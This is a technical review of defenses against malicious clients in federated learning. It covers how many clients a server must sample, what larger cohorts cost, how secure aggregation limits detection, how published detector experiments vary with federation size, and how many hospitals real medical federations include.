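Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, calculated how many clients a server must sample to keep every round of training safe. They studied FedAvg with a robust aggregation rule in place of the average. If the server samples only one client per round, an attacker controls any round in which a malicious client is drawn. If 20% of clients are malicious, the chance of drawing an honest client in 100 consecutive rounds is about two in ten billion.

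With a larger cohort, the server chooses a value for f that the number of attackers must not exceed in any of T rounds. The general form of the Chernoff bound says that attackers make up a share α or more of the cohort with a probability of at most e^(−n·D(α, q)), where

D(α, q) = α ln(α/q) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/(1 − q))

D measures how far the share α is from the expected share q. The chance of an unsafe round at any point in training is at most T times the chance for one round. If the server wants all T rounds to be safe with probability p, it can set T·e^(−n·D) equal to 1 − p and solve for n. Allouah and colleagues' condition is therefore

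n ≥ ln(T/(1 − p)) / D(f/n, q)

where f/n must lie between q and one half. A server that samples everyone doesn't need the condition.

Since f appears on both sides, the paper also derives a threshold for cohort size above which a suitable f always exists. It equals ln(4T/(1 − p)) / D(1/2, q), rounded up, plus 2. The number of rounds has little effect because it appears inside a logarithm. With 20% attackers, doubling the number of rounds requires about three more clients per round. The paper also proves that the threshold can't be much lower. If a cohort is smaller by more than a constant factor, any method that samples clients uniformly has a real chance of an unsafe round.

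A safe cohort still leaves some error. Allouah and colleagues prove that if each honest client takes K training steps per round, the squared gradient of the honest clients' average loss is of the order of

√((σ²/K + rζ²) / (nT)) + (f/n) · (σ²/K + ζ²)

plus terms that vanish faster as training continues. Here σ² is the noise in a client's gradients, ζ² measures how much the clients' data differs, and r is roughly the share of honest clients left out of a round. As in the earlier bound on training error, more rounds remove only the first term, and the damage that attackers can do remains. More local steps reduce the part that comes from noise, though not the part that comes from differences in the data.

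A larger cohort reduces the lasting error because the attackers' share varies less, which lets the server use a smaller f/n. But f/n can't fall below q, so the gain from adding clients is limited. Allouah and colleagues define a second threshold, beyond which the error is within a constant factor of the best possible. The table applies both formulas to a federation of 1,000 clients, 500 rounds and a 99% probability of staying safe throughout.

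| Malicious clients in the federation | Cohort size that guarantees safe rounds | Cohort size beyond which gains are limited |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26 | 369 |
| 20% | 57 | 186 |
| 30% | 143 | 308 |
| 40% | 601 | all 1,000 |

The second threshold is higher when 10% of clients are attackers than when 20% are. With fewer attackers, the best possible error is smaller, and the server needs a more accurate sample to get close to it.

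Values that agree within a constant factor can still differ considerably. The next table shows the smallest f that meets the condition for the federation with 20% attackers. The last column gives f/(n − 2f), the minimum κ for any rule, where κ is the coefficient that limits the rule's squared error relative to the variance of the honest updates.

| Cohort size n | Attackers the server must allow for | Share of cohort | Minimum κ |
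|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 28 | 49% | 28 |
| 100 | 41 | 41% | 2.3 |
| 186 | 65 | 35% | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 0.33 |

A cohort at the first threshold is only weakly safe, since an error of 28 times the honest variance would be very large. Most of the improvement comes between 57 and 186 clients, as the theory predicts. Sampling every client would still cut the minimum κ to less than a third of its value at 186 clients, but would require more than five times as many updates per round.

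Allouah and colleagues trained an image classifier on FEMNIST for 500 rounds with 150 clients, 30 of them malicious. The server combined nearest neighbor mixing with a trimmed mean and set f to half the cohort. Training failed whenever the server sampled fewer than 30 clients per round. Their formula would require 57, so the guarantee is conservative. The hypergeometric distribution gives a closer estimate. Over 500 rounds, the expected number of rounds in which attackers fill at least half the cohort is 14 with ten clients per round, 0.6 with 20 and 0.01 with 30. This suggests that attackers filling half the cohort by chance caused the failures, but smaller cohorts also gave noisier averages, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

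They then tested 150 clients, 15 of them attackers, using the cohort sizes from their theory: 26 clients per round on FEMNIST, with f = 11, and 29 on CIFAR-10, with f = 13. The average FEMNIST cohort would contain 2.6 attackers, so the server allowed for more than four times as many. An exact calculation shows that f = 9 would have been enough for a 99% chance of 500 safe rounds. The Chernoff bound gave a larger f because it is loose and does not account for the federation's small size. Using f = 9 would have lowered the minimum κ from 2.75 to 1.1. If all 150 clients had taken part, it would have been 0.13.

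### When the size of the cohort also varies

Allouah and colleagues assume that every sampled client replies, but phones lose their connection and satellites move out of range. Maric and Abbas model this by letting each client take part in a round independently with some probability, so both the cohort size and the number of attackers in it vary by chance. They call a round thin if it has few participants and exposed if the attackers' share reaches the limit the defense can tolerate.

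They simulated a federation of 200 clients, 15% of them malicious, with a limit of 33%. When each client took part 2% of the time, which makes four clients in an average round, 21% of rounds were exposed. Thin rounds are riskier on the whole because the attackers' share varies more, but the risk doesn't rise steadily as participation falls. In a large federation with 20% attackers and a limit of one half, the exposure for the smallest cohorts is:

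| Cohort size n | Attackers needed to fill at least half | Share of rounds exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 9.9% |
| 5 | 3 | 5.8% |
| 4 | 2 | 18.1% |
| 3 | 2 | 10.4% |
| 2 | 1 | 36% |
| 1 | 1 | 20% |

Going from six clients to five lowers the risk, because the attackers still need three places but have fewer chances to get them. When participation is extremely low, nearly every round that takes place has a single client, so exposure approaches 20%, the attackers' share of the federation.

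Maric and Abbas also simulated the effect on learning, measuring only how far a vector of parameters was from its target. They don't name a dataset or a neural network, so the result is weak evidence about accuracy in practice. Attackers reversed the sign of their updates, and the server used the coordinate-wise median. The error fell below 0.001 with 30% participation but stayed near 0.01 with 3%. Maric and Abbas attribute the higher error to exposed rounds, which they put at about 21% of the total, but their formula gives about 16% for this setting. The median also tolerates attackers making up as much as half of the sampled clients, not a third, and they would reach half in only about 5% of rounds. Part of the remaining error may therefore have come from averaging over only six clients.

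They recommend that the server skip any round whose cohort is below a minimum size. For Krum, they suggest a minimum of 2f + 3 clients, where f is the expected number of attackers. This rule is too weak because a cohort can contain more attackers than expected. If 20% of clients are attackers, a cohort of five meets the minimum, since one attacker is expected, but 26% of such cohorts contain two or more, which violates Krum's condition. The server needs a value of f that the number of attackers will rarely exceed, as in Allouah and colleagues' condition.

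In the simulation with 3% participation, requiring at least eight clients removed the visible spikes in the error but slowed learning considerably, because only about a quarter of rounds have that many participants. Even with this minimum, malicious clients would make up half the participants about once in the 300 simulated rounds. In the last simulation, the server instead stored updates from successive rounds until it had at least eight. This removed the late spikes without slowing learning. In real training, the stored updates would come from slightly different versions of the model, which would add to the differences between honest clients.

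All of these calculations assume that attackers are no more likely to take part than anyone else. If malicious clients participate with probability p_B and honest ones with probability p_H, their expected share of the participants is about

F·p_B / (F·p_B + (N − F)·p_H)

If 10% of clients are malicious and are available 30% of the time, while honest phones are available only 3% of the time, malicious clients make up 53% of the average cohort. Sampling more clients then makes a malicious majority more likely, because a larger sample more closely matches the pool of available clients, most of which are malicious. Maric and Abbas suggest that the server cap the influence of clients whose participation differs greatly from what is normal for honest ones.

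Another way to limit the damage is to restrict how far the model can move in a single round. Allouah and colleagues discuss a method by Malinovsky and co-authors that clips updates so that even a malicious majority has limited influence. However, its analysis requires all clients to take part in a fraction of the rounds, which a phone network can't arrange, and the remaining error grows as that fraction shrinks.

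### What a larger cohort costs

Every extra client in a round has to download the model and send back an update. For a model with 100 million parameters stored in four bytes each, an update is 0.4 gigabytes. A cohort of 20 sends the server 8 gigabytes per round, and a cohort of 200 sends 80 gigabytes.

If the total number of updates is fixed, the server has to choose between larger rounds and more of them. Ten thousand updates are enough for 1,000 rounds of ten clients, 500 rounds of 20 or 100 rounds of 100. In a large federation with 20% attackers, attackers would make up at least half the cohort in an average of about 33 rounds under the first plan, 1.3 under the second and practically none under the third. Without attackers, the main error term in Allouah and colleagues' result depends on the total number of updates, nT, so it is about the same for all three plans. Other terms in their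 full result depend only on the number of rounds and are smallest under the first plan. The server therefore has some reason to prefer many small rounds if it expects no attack, but a strong reason to avoid them if its defense relies on comparing clients' updates with each other.

With a fixed number of rounds, each added client also helps ordinary training less. The same term shrinks as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many clients. Going from 10 clients to 40 requires 30 more updates per round, and halving the term again requires another 120.

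Larger cohorts also tend to make rounds slower, because the usual synchronous procedure waits for the slowest client. If each client independently has a 5% chance of needing more than ten minutes, at least one client will exceed that time in 40% of rounds with ten clients, 64% with 20 and over 99% with 100. Defenses that give clients extra work add to the delay. Syros and colleagues consider FLIP's client-side training feasible for ten clients per round but impractical for large deployments.

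The server can set a time limit, which Dao and colleagues' software allows, but this can favor the attacker. Suppose a cohort of 20 has four attackers who always reply promptly, and four of the 16 honest clients miss the deadline. The attackers' share rises from 20% to 25%. If the slow clients are old phones or small clinics, the server also loses the updates most likely to be unusual.

A hospital consortium that has to recruit new members to enlarge its cohort may not be able to check them as carefully as it checked the existing ones. Suppose eight hospitals each have a 2% chance of being compromised, and the consortium admits 32 more with a 10% chance each. The expected share of compromised members rises from 2% to 8.4%, and the expected number from 0.16 to 3.4. The server can estimate what normal updates look like much more accurately, but it also faces more attackers, who can work together.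 Recruiting helps most when the new members are about as trustworthy as the old ones.

In a federation with open enrollment, one attacker can register many clients under false identities, so the number of clients no longer shows how many independent parties take part. If an attacker adds 100 false clients to 100 honest ones, every rule that depends on an honest majority loses its guarantee, whatever the size of the cohort. *FedLNS* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026), a defense for federated language models, explicitly excludes this case. It assumes that clients keep the same identity throughout and that fewer than half are malicious.

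The server's work grows faster than the cohort when a rule compares every pair of updates. A cohort of n clients has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 10 for five clients, 4,950 for a hundred and 499,500 for a thousand. Each comparison covers all d parameters. Some rules require even more computation. Allouah and colleagues note that an earlier robust method needs time proportional to n³d when there are fewer clients than parameters, so doubling the cohort makes it take eight times as long.

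For small models this hardly matters. In Dao and colleagues' tests with handwritten characters and 30 clients per round, combining the updates took 0.35 seconds with plain averaging and 0.44 with Krum. If computing distances accounted for the whole difference, it would take about 100 seconds for a thousand clients. Memory may become a problem sooner. The server can compute an average by adding each update to a running total and then deleting it, but to compare all pairs, it normally has to keep every update. A thousand updates of 0.4 gigabytes each take up 400 gigabytes.

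FedLNS reduces this work by comparing only the changes in a language model's normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside the network and contain a small fraction of its parameters. The server also stores the latest changes it has received from each client, so it can compare a small cohort with a larger group. It doesn't update the model until it has stored enough of these changes. Li and colleagues tested the method with 200 clients, but they don't consider attackers who deliberately make their normalization layers look normal.

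### Secure aggregation leaves fewer updates to compare

Many federations use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates, because an individual update can reveal something about the data behind it. If the server receives one sum for the whole cohort, it can't compare clients, however large the cohort is.

A compromise is to divide the clients into groups and reveal one sum per group. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2025) uses overlapping groups, an idea from medical testing, where laboratories pool samples from several people to reduce the number of tests. In the paper's example with five clients, clients 1, 2 and 4 form one group and clients 2, 3 and 5 form the other. If only the first group tests positive for an attack, the second group's result clears clients 2, 3 and 5, leaving clients 1 and 4 as suspects. The server can't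 tell which of those two is malicious without another group that separates them.

More groups would identify attackers more precisely but reveal more about each client. The server can add and subtract the sums it receives, and if one combination left a single client's update, that client would have no privacy. Xhemrishi and colleagues prove that the protection equals that of ordinary secure aggregation among r clients, where r is the smallest number of clients that any such combination can contain (three in the example).

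Grouping clients makes an honest majority harder to preserve. Suppose the server randomly divides 20 clients, four of them malicious, into four groups of five. Although 80% of the clients are honest, on average 72% of the groups contain at least one attacker. At least three of the four groups contain an attacker in 75% of cases, and all four do in 13%. A rule that treats the majority of group averages as normal would therefore usually be relying on contaminated groups.

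Averaging within groups also hides individual attackers. If one of the 20 clients shifts its update by 4σ, its group's average shifts by only 0.8σ. The honest noise in that average shrinks only to 0.45σ, so the shift is 1.8 standard deviations instead of 4. The earlier t-test caught a single 4σ attacker among 20 separate clients 90% of the time. With four group averages and the same 1% false-alarm rate, now counted per group, it would flag the attacker's group only about 6.5% of the time, and it would still not identify which of the five members was responsible.

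FedGT needs only one group without attackers, not a majority, as long as a small validation dataset can reveal the attack. The server clusters the group models by their performance on that dataset and by the main direction in which their parameters differ, then treats the best-performing cluster as clean. If every group contains an attacker and the server detects this, it flags all the clients, including honest ones. Xhemrishi and colleagues therefore choose the groups so that the chance of contaminating all of them stays below a set limit, which also caps the number of attackers the design can handle.

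They tested the method on image data with 15 and 30 clients, against attackers who had corrupted their training data before training began. They consider such data poisoning the main threat among established organizations, where an outsider is unlikely to control a client during training. The method adds only modest communication because the server tests the groups in a single round and then trains with the remaining clients.

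The server can also compare clients under secure aggregation without seeing their updates. Xhemrishi and colleagues describe an earlier protocol in which clients exchange encoded pieces of their updates, and the server learns only the distance between each pair of updates. It can then run Multi-Krum on all n clients, which avoids the information loss caused by grouping them. They caution that it isn't clear how much private information the distances reveal.

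## Experiments that vary the number of clients

The idealized t-test predicts that detection declines little as the number of clients falls to about 20, but declines steeply below that. An experiment could check this by training the same model with the same defense in federations of different sizes. A few papers report such experiments, but most of these use at least 50 clients in every federation.

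Cao and colleagues ran the earliest of these experiments, testing FLTrust with 50 to 400 clients. In *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied the size of a federation from 60 to 150 clients. In a separate experiment, they drew 20 to 100 clients per round from a federation of 100. Mahdavi and colleagues tested TinyGuard with 50, 100 and 150 clients. The table gives the number of examples per client on the assumption that the whole training set is divided among the clients.

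| Sweep | Data and attacks | Malicious share | Clients per round | Examples per client | Result, from fewest clients to most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | MNIST, four attacks | 20% | 50 to 400, everyone takes part | 1,200 to 150 | FLTrust's error stays close to that of an unattacked model |
| Dou and colleagues, federation size | CIFAR-10, six attacks | 30% | 60 to 150, everyone takes part | 833 to 333 | Seven detectors classify 82% to 83% of clients correctly on average |
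| Dou and colleagues, cohort size | CIFAR-10, six attacks | 30% of the federation | 20 to 100, drawn from 100 | 500 | The same seven detectors again average 82% to 83% |
| Mahdavi and colleagues | MNIST, reversed updates | 20% | 50 to 150, everyone takes part | 1,200 to 400 | "Detection precision" stays at 0.80, and accuracy rises from 67.8% to 82.7% |

None of the papers reports repeating its sweep with new random splits of the data, so a difference of a few points may be chance. Only Dou and colleagues measure how well the server classifies clients in a way that can be compared across different numbers of clients.

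### What changes along with the number of clients

Changing the number of clients also changes either the total amount of training data or the amount each client holds. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so 50 clients get 1,200 each. With five clients, each can get 12,000 images, which keeps the total the same, or 1,200 images, which cuts the total to 6,000 and makes the model worse even without an attack. The three sweeps of federation size keep the total amount of data and the share of attackers fixed, so each client has less data as the federation grows.

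In two of the papers, honest updates in a single round vary by about the same amount at every federation size, even though clients hold less data in larger federations. Each client in Cao and colleagues' experiments computes its MNIST update from a single batch of 32 images per round, and each client in Dou and colleagues' experiments uses a batch of 64. A batch of 32 from a random set of 150 images is about as noisy as one from a random set of 1,200. Clients with smaller datasets do reuse the same images more often, which could matter to a defense that tracks clients over time.

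Yin and colleagues' formula, α/√m + 1/√(nm), shows how much change to expect in this design. The table gives its attacker and noise terms for m = 32 examples per gradient and 20% attackers (α = 0.2), with constants set to 1.

| Clients | Attacker term | Noise term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.035 | 0.079 | 0.114 |
| 50 | 0.035 | 0.025 | 0.060 |
| 400 | 0.035 | 0.009 | 0.044 |

Increasing the number of clients from 50 to 400 lowers the sum by about a quarter, while reducing it from 50 to five nearly doubles the sum. At 50 clients, the attackers already contribute more to the sum than the noise does, so an experiment that tests only 50 or more clients covers a range where the noise makes little difference.

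Larger federations also train on more data per round, which alone can improve the model. With batches of 32, the server averages gradients from 1,600 images per round with 50 clients and from 12,800 with 400. Over 2,000 rounds, Cao and colleagues' default for MNIST, a federation of 400 clients processes eight times as many images as one of 50.

The attack can also change with the number of clients. In the Scaling attack, malicious clients train a backdoor into their models and then multiply their updates so that averaging doesn't dilute it. Cao and colleagues set the multiplier equal to the number of clients, so malicious updates are 50 times their original length in the smallest federation and 400 times in the largest. With five clients, the same rule would multiply a malicious update by only five, making it harder to detect by its length.

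In both papers' experiments, honest clients also typically have peers with similar data, unlike the lone children's hospital. The papers divide the clients into as many groups as there are classes, ten for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and send half of the images of each class to one group. Half of each client's images then belong to a single class. With 50 clients, each group has five members, of whom four are honest on average, so a typical honest client has three honest peers with the same main class. With five clients, half of the ten groups would be empty, and the experimenter would need another way to divide the data.

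### FLTrust and its rivals from 50 to 400 clients

Cao and colleagues compared FLTrust with plain averaging, Krum, the trimmed mean and the median on MNIST digits divided unevenly among clients. They used the Scaling attack and three untargeted attacks, which push the model as far as possible in the wrong direction. The Krum attack targets Krum, the Trim attack targets the trimmed mean and the median, and the adaptive attack targets FLTrust. In each attack, the attacker knew every client's update and the server's rule. The server knew the exact number of attackers, which gave Krum and the trimmed mean an advantage.

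At every federation size tested, FLTrust under attack had a similar error to plain averaging without an attack, and the Scaling attack almost never succeeded against it. One would expect this, because FLTrust scores each client against the server's own reference. The paper plots only the model's error and the backdoor's success rate, so the results don't show how many honest clients got a trust score of zero.

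Untargeted attacks caused large errors in the rules that compare clients with each other. With 100 clients, the Krum attack raised Krum's error from 10% to 91%, and the Trim attack raised the trimmed mean's error from 6% to 23% and the median's from 6% to 43%. Cao and colleagues also found large errors for these rules when they varied the number of clients up to 400. Adding clients while a fifth of them remained malicious did not make these rules robust, which is consistent with an attacker term that doesn't depend on n.

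The same paper also includes two smaller federations, though it doesn't vary their size. One consists of 30 smartphone users, 6 of them malicious, whose phones' sensors record activities such as walking and sitting. The other divides 4,000 images of colorectal tissue among 40 clients, 8 of them malicious. The table compares errors under the Trim attack in these two federations and in the one with 100 clients.

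| Federation | Clients | Trimmed mean | Median | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone activity | 30 | 36% | 13% | 5% |
| Tissue images | 40 | 55% | 44% | 13% |
| Handwritten digits | 100 | 23% | 43% | 6% |

The median did best in the smallest federation and about equally badly in the other two. The phone task used data from real users and a linear classifier, while the tissue task used a deep network. Such differences between tasks easily outweigh the effect of going from 100 clients to 30, so one can't combine tests on different datasets to measure the effect of the number of clients.

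### Seven detectors from 60 to 150 clients

Dou and colleagues mainly study SafeFL, a defense that tests client models on artificial data. In each of the first 25 rounds on CIFAR-10, the server groups the clients' models by similarity, averages the largest group and saves the result. It then constructs 100 artificial examples such that training on them approximately reproduces the steps between the saved models. In later rounds, it computes each client model's loss on these examples. There are two versions: SafeFL-CL keeps the clients whose losses form the largest cluster, and SafeFL-ML keeps those whose loss is no higher than the median.

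The experiments compared SafeFL with seven existing detectors, including FLTrust, FLDetector and FLAME, which looks for clusters among the clients' models. FLTrust doesn't flag clients by itself, so the comparison counted a client as malicious unless its model agreed in direction with the server's. The six attacks were the Trim attack, the Scaling attack, a distributed backdoor attack that splits the backdoor's trigger among the malicious clients, two mixtures of these, and an adaptive attack by someone who knows the defense.

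For the sweep, the paper gives only detection accuracy, the share of clients that the server classifies correctly. A server that flags no clients scores 0.70 when 30% of them are malicious, and this baseline changes with the share of attackers. In a sweep with one attacker at every size, the same server would score 0.80 with five clients and 0.99 with 100.

The paper reports separate detection and false-alarm rates for the default federation of 100 clients, but the column headings appear to be swapped. It defines the false positive rate as the share of honest clients that a defense flags. For FLDetector on STL-10, another set of photographs, it lists a false positive rate of 1.00, a false negative rate of 0.00 and a detection accuracy of 0.70 under one of the mixed attacks. Those error rates would mean that FLDetector flagged every client, but its accuracy would then be only 0.30, because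 30% of the clients are malicious. An accuracy of 0.70 is consistent with flagging no clients, so the headings have evidently been swapped. The other entries checked against their detection accuracy also fit only this reading. The next table gives the CIFAR-10 rates with the headings exchanged.

| Defense, 100 clients | False alarms, no attack | Trim attack: detected | Trim attack: false alarms | Adaptive attack: detected | Adaptive attack: false alarms |
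|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 43% | 91% | 28% | 66% | 18% |
| FLDetector | 35% | 98% | 5% | 80% | 13% |
| FLTrust | 18% | 84% | 15% | 63% | 27% |
| SafeFL-CL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 97% | 6% |

Even with 100 clients, FLAME and FLDetector rejected more than a third of honest clients in rounds without an attack. FLAME flagged nearly as many clients when none were malicious (43) as when 30 carried out the Trim attack (about 47). FLTrust's rates are the only ones in the table that might carry over to a small federation, because they don't depend on the other clients. If they do carry over, a server with four honest hospitals and one attacker would reject an average of 0.6 honest hospitals per round under the Trim attack.

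Some results from the experiment that varies the number of clients are unusable, so the table below leaves out one mixed attack and both versions of SafeFL, and averages results over the other five attacks. Almost all the figures for the omitted attack duplicate those for the other mixed attack and contradict results elsewhere in the paper. SafeFL's figures for the Scaling attack with 60 to 150 clients are identical to its figures for 0% to 40% malicious clients. SafeFL-ML's scores are higher than its rule allows. The rule flags every client with a loss above the median, which is half of them, so with 30% attackers it can classify at most 80% of clients correctly. Its reported scores under the Trim attack are 0.90 to 0.96.

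| Detection accuracy | 60 clients | 80 | 100 | 120 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| FLDetector | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| FLTrust | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| All seven detectors | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

FLTrust can serve as a rough control, since any change in its score with federation size must come from something other than the number of peers, such as a differently trained model or chance. Its score varied by 3 to 7 points over the sweep, depending on the attack. FLAME's and FLDetector's scores varied only slightly more, by 4 to 9 and 4 to 10 points. Under the Trim attack, for instance, FLAME improved from 0.74 with 60 clients to 0.83 with 150, while FLTrust improved from 0.79 to 0.86.

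FLDetector shows the clearest pattern. It gains 6 points between 60 and 100 clients, then loses 3 by 150, and it does best at 100 clients under four of the five attacks. All other experiments on this dataset used 100 clients, so the peak may reflect settings that happened to suit that number.

Differences between papers are larger than any of these changes. Cao and colleagues found that the Scaling attack succeeded against FLTrust in 2% of attempts on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients. Dou and colleagues reported a success rate of 45% with the same number of clients, the same type of network and the same method of dividing the data. Dou and colleagues used 30% attackers instead of 20%, but Cao and colleagues had found FLTrust robust against even higher shares. Over this range, the number of clients evidently matters less than details of the setup that neither sweep varies.

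### Cohorts of 20 drawn from a federation of 100

Dou and colleagues' other experiment better isolates the effect of cohort size. The federation always had 100 clients, 30 of them malicious, and the server sampled 20, 30, 50, 80 or all 100 clients per round. Each client kept the same roughly 500 examples, so neither the data per client nor the total changed. The malicious share averaged 30% but varied from round to round.

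The experiment also comes closer to the situation of an honest client with unusual data. With 20 clients per round, the average cohort has two members from each of the ten data groups. If seven of the ten clients in every group are honest, an honest client is the only honest member of its group in the cohort about 27% of the time. The next table averages the results over all six attacks.

| Detection accuracy | 20 per round | 30 | 50 | 80 | 100 |
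|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| FLDetector | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| FLTrust | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| SafeFL-CL | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| All seven existing detectors | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Cutting the cohort from 100 to 20 clients reduced the detection performance of the seven existing detectors by an average of one percentage point. This is the best evidence in these papers against a gradual loss of detection over that range. It applies to moderately uneven data, in which every client had some images from most classes, and to detectors that already made many mistakes with 100 clients.

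FLDetector is the exception, probably because clients missed rounds rather than because it had fewer updates to compare. Under the Trim attack, it scored 0.96 when all 100 clients took part in each round, and 0.75 when either 80 or 20 of them did. In the other experiment, it scored 0.95 in a federation of 80 clients who all took part in every round. Both experiments gave it 80 updates to compare, but its score was 0.20 lower when clients sometimes missed a round. FLDetector predicts each client's update from the previous one, so missed rounds leave gaps in the record it relies on. The results under the Scaling attack fit this explanation less well, since FLDetector scored 0.99 with 80 of 100 clients taking part and 0.79 with 20.

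FLTrust's results again vary for no clear reason. Under the Trim attack, it scored between 0.93 and 0.96 at every cohort size from 20 to 80, then 0.85 with all 100 clients. FLTrust's rule does not readily explain the drop of about 9 points between 80 and 100 clients, so smaller differences in the other rows deserve little weight.

Averaging over rounds also conceals rare failures. When the server draws 20 clients from this federation, attackers make up at least half the cohort in about 3% of rounds, or 46 of the 1,500 rounds that Dou and colleagues trained for. If a defense misclassified every client in those rounds, its average score would fall by only about 3 points. The damage to the model might be much greater, but the paper doesn't report its accuracy for this experiment.

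### TinyGuard and FIDELIS

Mahdavi and colleagues tested TinyGuard with 20% of clients reversing their updates. Detection precision was 0.800 with 50 clients and 0.801 with 100 and 150. They take this as confirmation that the method works equally well in larger federations. The tables don't include the number of attackers TinyGuard caught or the number of honest clients it flagged.

A precision of 0.80 is suspicious because it equals the share of honest clients. If "precision" here means the share of clients classified correctly, a server that flagged nobody would score 0.80 with any number of clients and at any threshold. The reported precision did stay between 0.798 and 0.800 when Mahdavi and colleagues quadrupled the threshold.

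TinyGuard's design makes this reading more plausible. Almost all of the summary statistics it compares, such as an update's length and the proportion of values near zero, stay the same when every value in the update is multiplied by −1. Only the mean and the skewness, a measure of asymmetry, change sign. Unless the attackers also lengthened their updates, TinyGuard would have had very little to detect.

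The rise in accuracy from 67.8% to 82.7% doesn't show that detection improved either. If 20% of clients reverse their updates and the server simply averages everything, the averaged update still points in the honest direction, with 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of its full strength, so the model learns more slowly but still learns. More clients make this weakened average less noisy. The paper also lists an accuracy of 95.3% for what seems to be the same setting with 50 clients. That is 27.5 points above the 67.8% figure, and the difference is nearly twice the gain from tripling the number of clients.

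*FIDELIS* (Carney, Dagher and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with no central server. Each client trains a "judge", a model that recognizes abnormal training behavior, on a public dataset. The clients then vote for one judge, apply it to every update and accept the updates that more than half of them approve. The judge learns what is normal from simulated training on public data, so it doesn't need many clients' updates for comparison. More clients add votes, but honest clients who apply the same judge to the same update should all reach the same verdict.

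Carney and colleagues say that creating the judge scales well as the number of clients increases. That claim is about the resources required, but accuracy depends mainly on whether the clients elect a good judge, and having more clients may not help with that. Clients test each candidate only by checking whether it accepts clean data, so a malicious client could submit a judge that accepts everything, and it would pass. If that client also voted against all the other judges, its own would win by one vote, whether the federation had five clients or 150. Carney and colleagues assume that malicious clients follow the protocol, which may rule out dishonest votes, but the judge that accepts everything would still tie for first place.

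### Below 20 clients

None of these papers tests Multi-Krum, DnC, DeFL or FLTrust at several cohort sizes below 20 in its main results or ablations. The sweeps include Krum but not Multi-Krum, DnC or DeFL. The papers' discussions of limitations don't mention small federations. Mahdavi and colleagues name their maximum of 150 clients as a limitation and plan to test thousands.

Earlier tests with small cohorts each used only one cohort size. Shejwalkar tested DnC on CIFAR-10, and Dao and colleagues tested Multi-Krum, both with ten clients per round. These tests show that a defense can work with ten clients under favorable conditions. All the clients in Shejwalkar's test had similar data, and the server in Dao and colleagues' test knew the number of attackers. Neither test was repeated with 50 or 100 clients, so the results don't show how much the small cohort reduced detection.

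The flat curves are therefore evidence against a steady decline from hundreds of clients down to 20, but not against a collapse below 20. The idealized t-test predicts such a collapse, but only a small decline before it, with its detection rate falling from 94% at 50 clients to 90% at 20. With 30% attackers and an unchanged false-alarm rate, that would lower detection accuracy by 1.2 points. This is far less than the unexplained variation in FLTrust's scores, so the curves in these experiments would look flat even if the t-test's predictions were exactly right.

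Experiments that vary the number of clients among small values would be easier to interpret, because the predicted differences are much larger there. The table shows roughly how many independent attackers a test would need, for each number of clients, to have an 80% chance of confirming the t-test's prediction at the 5% significance level.

| Sizes compared | Predicted detection rates | Attackers needed at each size |
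|---|---|---|
| 5 and 10 clients | 40% and 79% | 21 |
| 10 and 20 clients | 79% and 90% | 170 |
| 20 and 50 clients | 90% and 94% | 720 |

An independent attacker is a newly chosen client in a newly divided dataset. Further rounds with the same attacker are only partly independent, because they reuse the same clients and data. Comparing five clients with ten would take 21 short training runs at each size, with one attacker in each run. The attacker would then be 20% of the clients in the smaller group and 10% in the larger, so a rule that compares all the updates with each other could do worse at five clients because of the higher share of attackers as well as the noise.

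To separate the effect of the number of clients from the effect of the attackers' share, the experimenter could add a series with two attackers among ten clients, which keeps the share at 20%. Each client would need the same number of examples in every series, and the server should score the clients' updates against a model trained in advance, so that the model's quality doesn't change with the number of clients. The multiplier in the Scaling attack would also have to stay the same. Running FLTrust on the same updates would provide a control, since the trust score it gives a client shouldn't change when other clients leave.

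## The size of real federations and of the tests in defense papers

Few experiments compare cohorts of fewer than 20 clients, although many hospital federations are about that size or smaller. In the hospital projects described below, 3 to 49 hospitals trained the model.

### How many hospitals train the model

The Federated Tumor Segmentation initiative (FeTS) trained a model to outline glioblastoma, a brain tumor, on MRI scans. Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022), in *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, call it the largest federated study up to that time, with 71 sites on six continents and 6,314 patients. However, the server could receive at most 50 updates in a round. Forty-nine sites trained the model as separate clients, and the team added the already public scans from 16 other sites as a single extra client. The remaining six sites only tested the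 finished model.

A smaller project also had fewer training clients than sites. *Federated deep learning for detecting COVID-19 lung abnormalities in CT* (2021) covers seven centers, but only three hospitals, all in Hong Kong, trained the model. The other four datasets, from mainland China and Germany, were used to test it.

Two projects had about 20 hospitals each. *Federated Learning used for predicting outcomes in SARS-COV-2 patients* (Flores, Dayan and colleagues, 2021) presented EXAM, which predicts how much oxygen a COVID-19 patient will need. Pati and colleagues report that EXAM had 20 sites and that an earlier breast cancer project had five. *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025) compared several methods on the records of 21 Brazilian hospitals.

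| Project | Sites in the study | Clients that trained | One client's share, if all count equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 CT scans | 7 | 3 | 33% |
| Breast cancer | 5 | 5 | 20% |
| EXAM | 20 | 20 | 5% |
| Brazilian hospitals | 21 | 21 | 5% |
| FeTS | 71 | 49, plus one for public data | 2% |

In the Brazilian comparison, hospitals with fewer than 500 patients gained most from the shared model. Updates computed from so few patients are also the noisiest, so a defense that filters out outliers is most likely to reject the updates from these hospitals.

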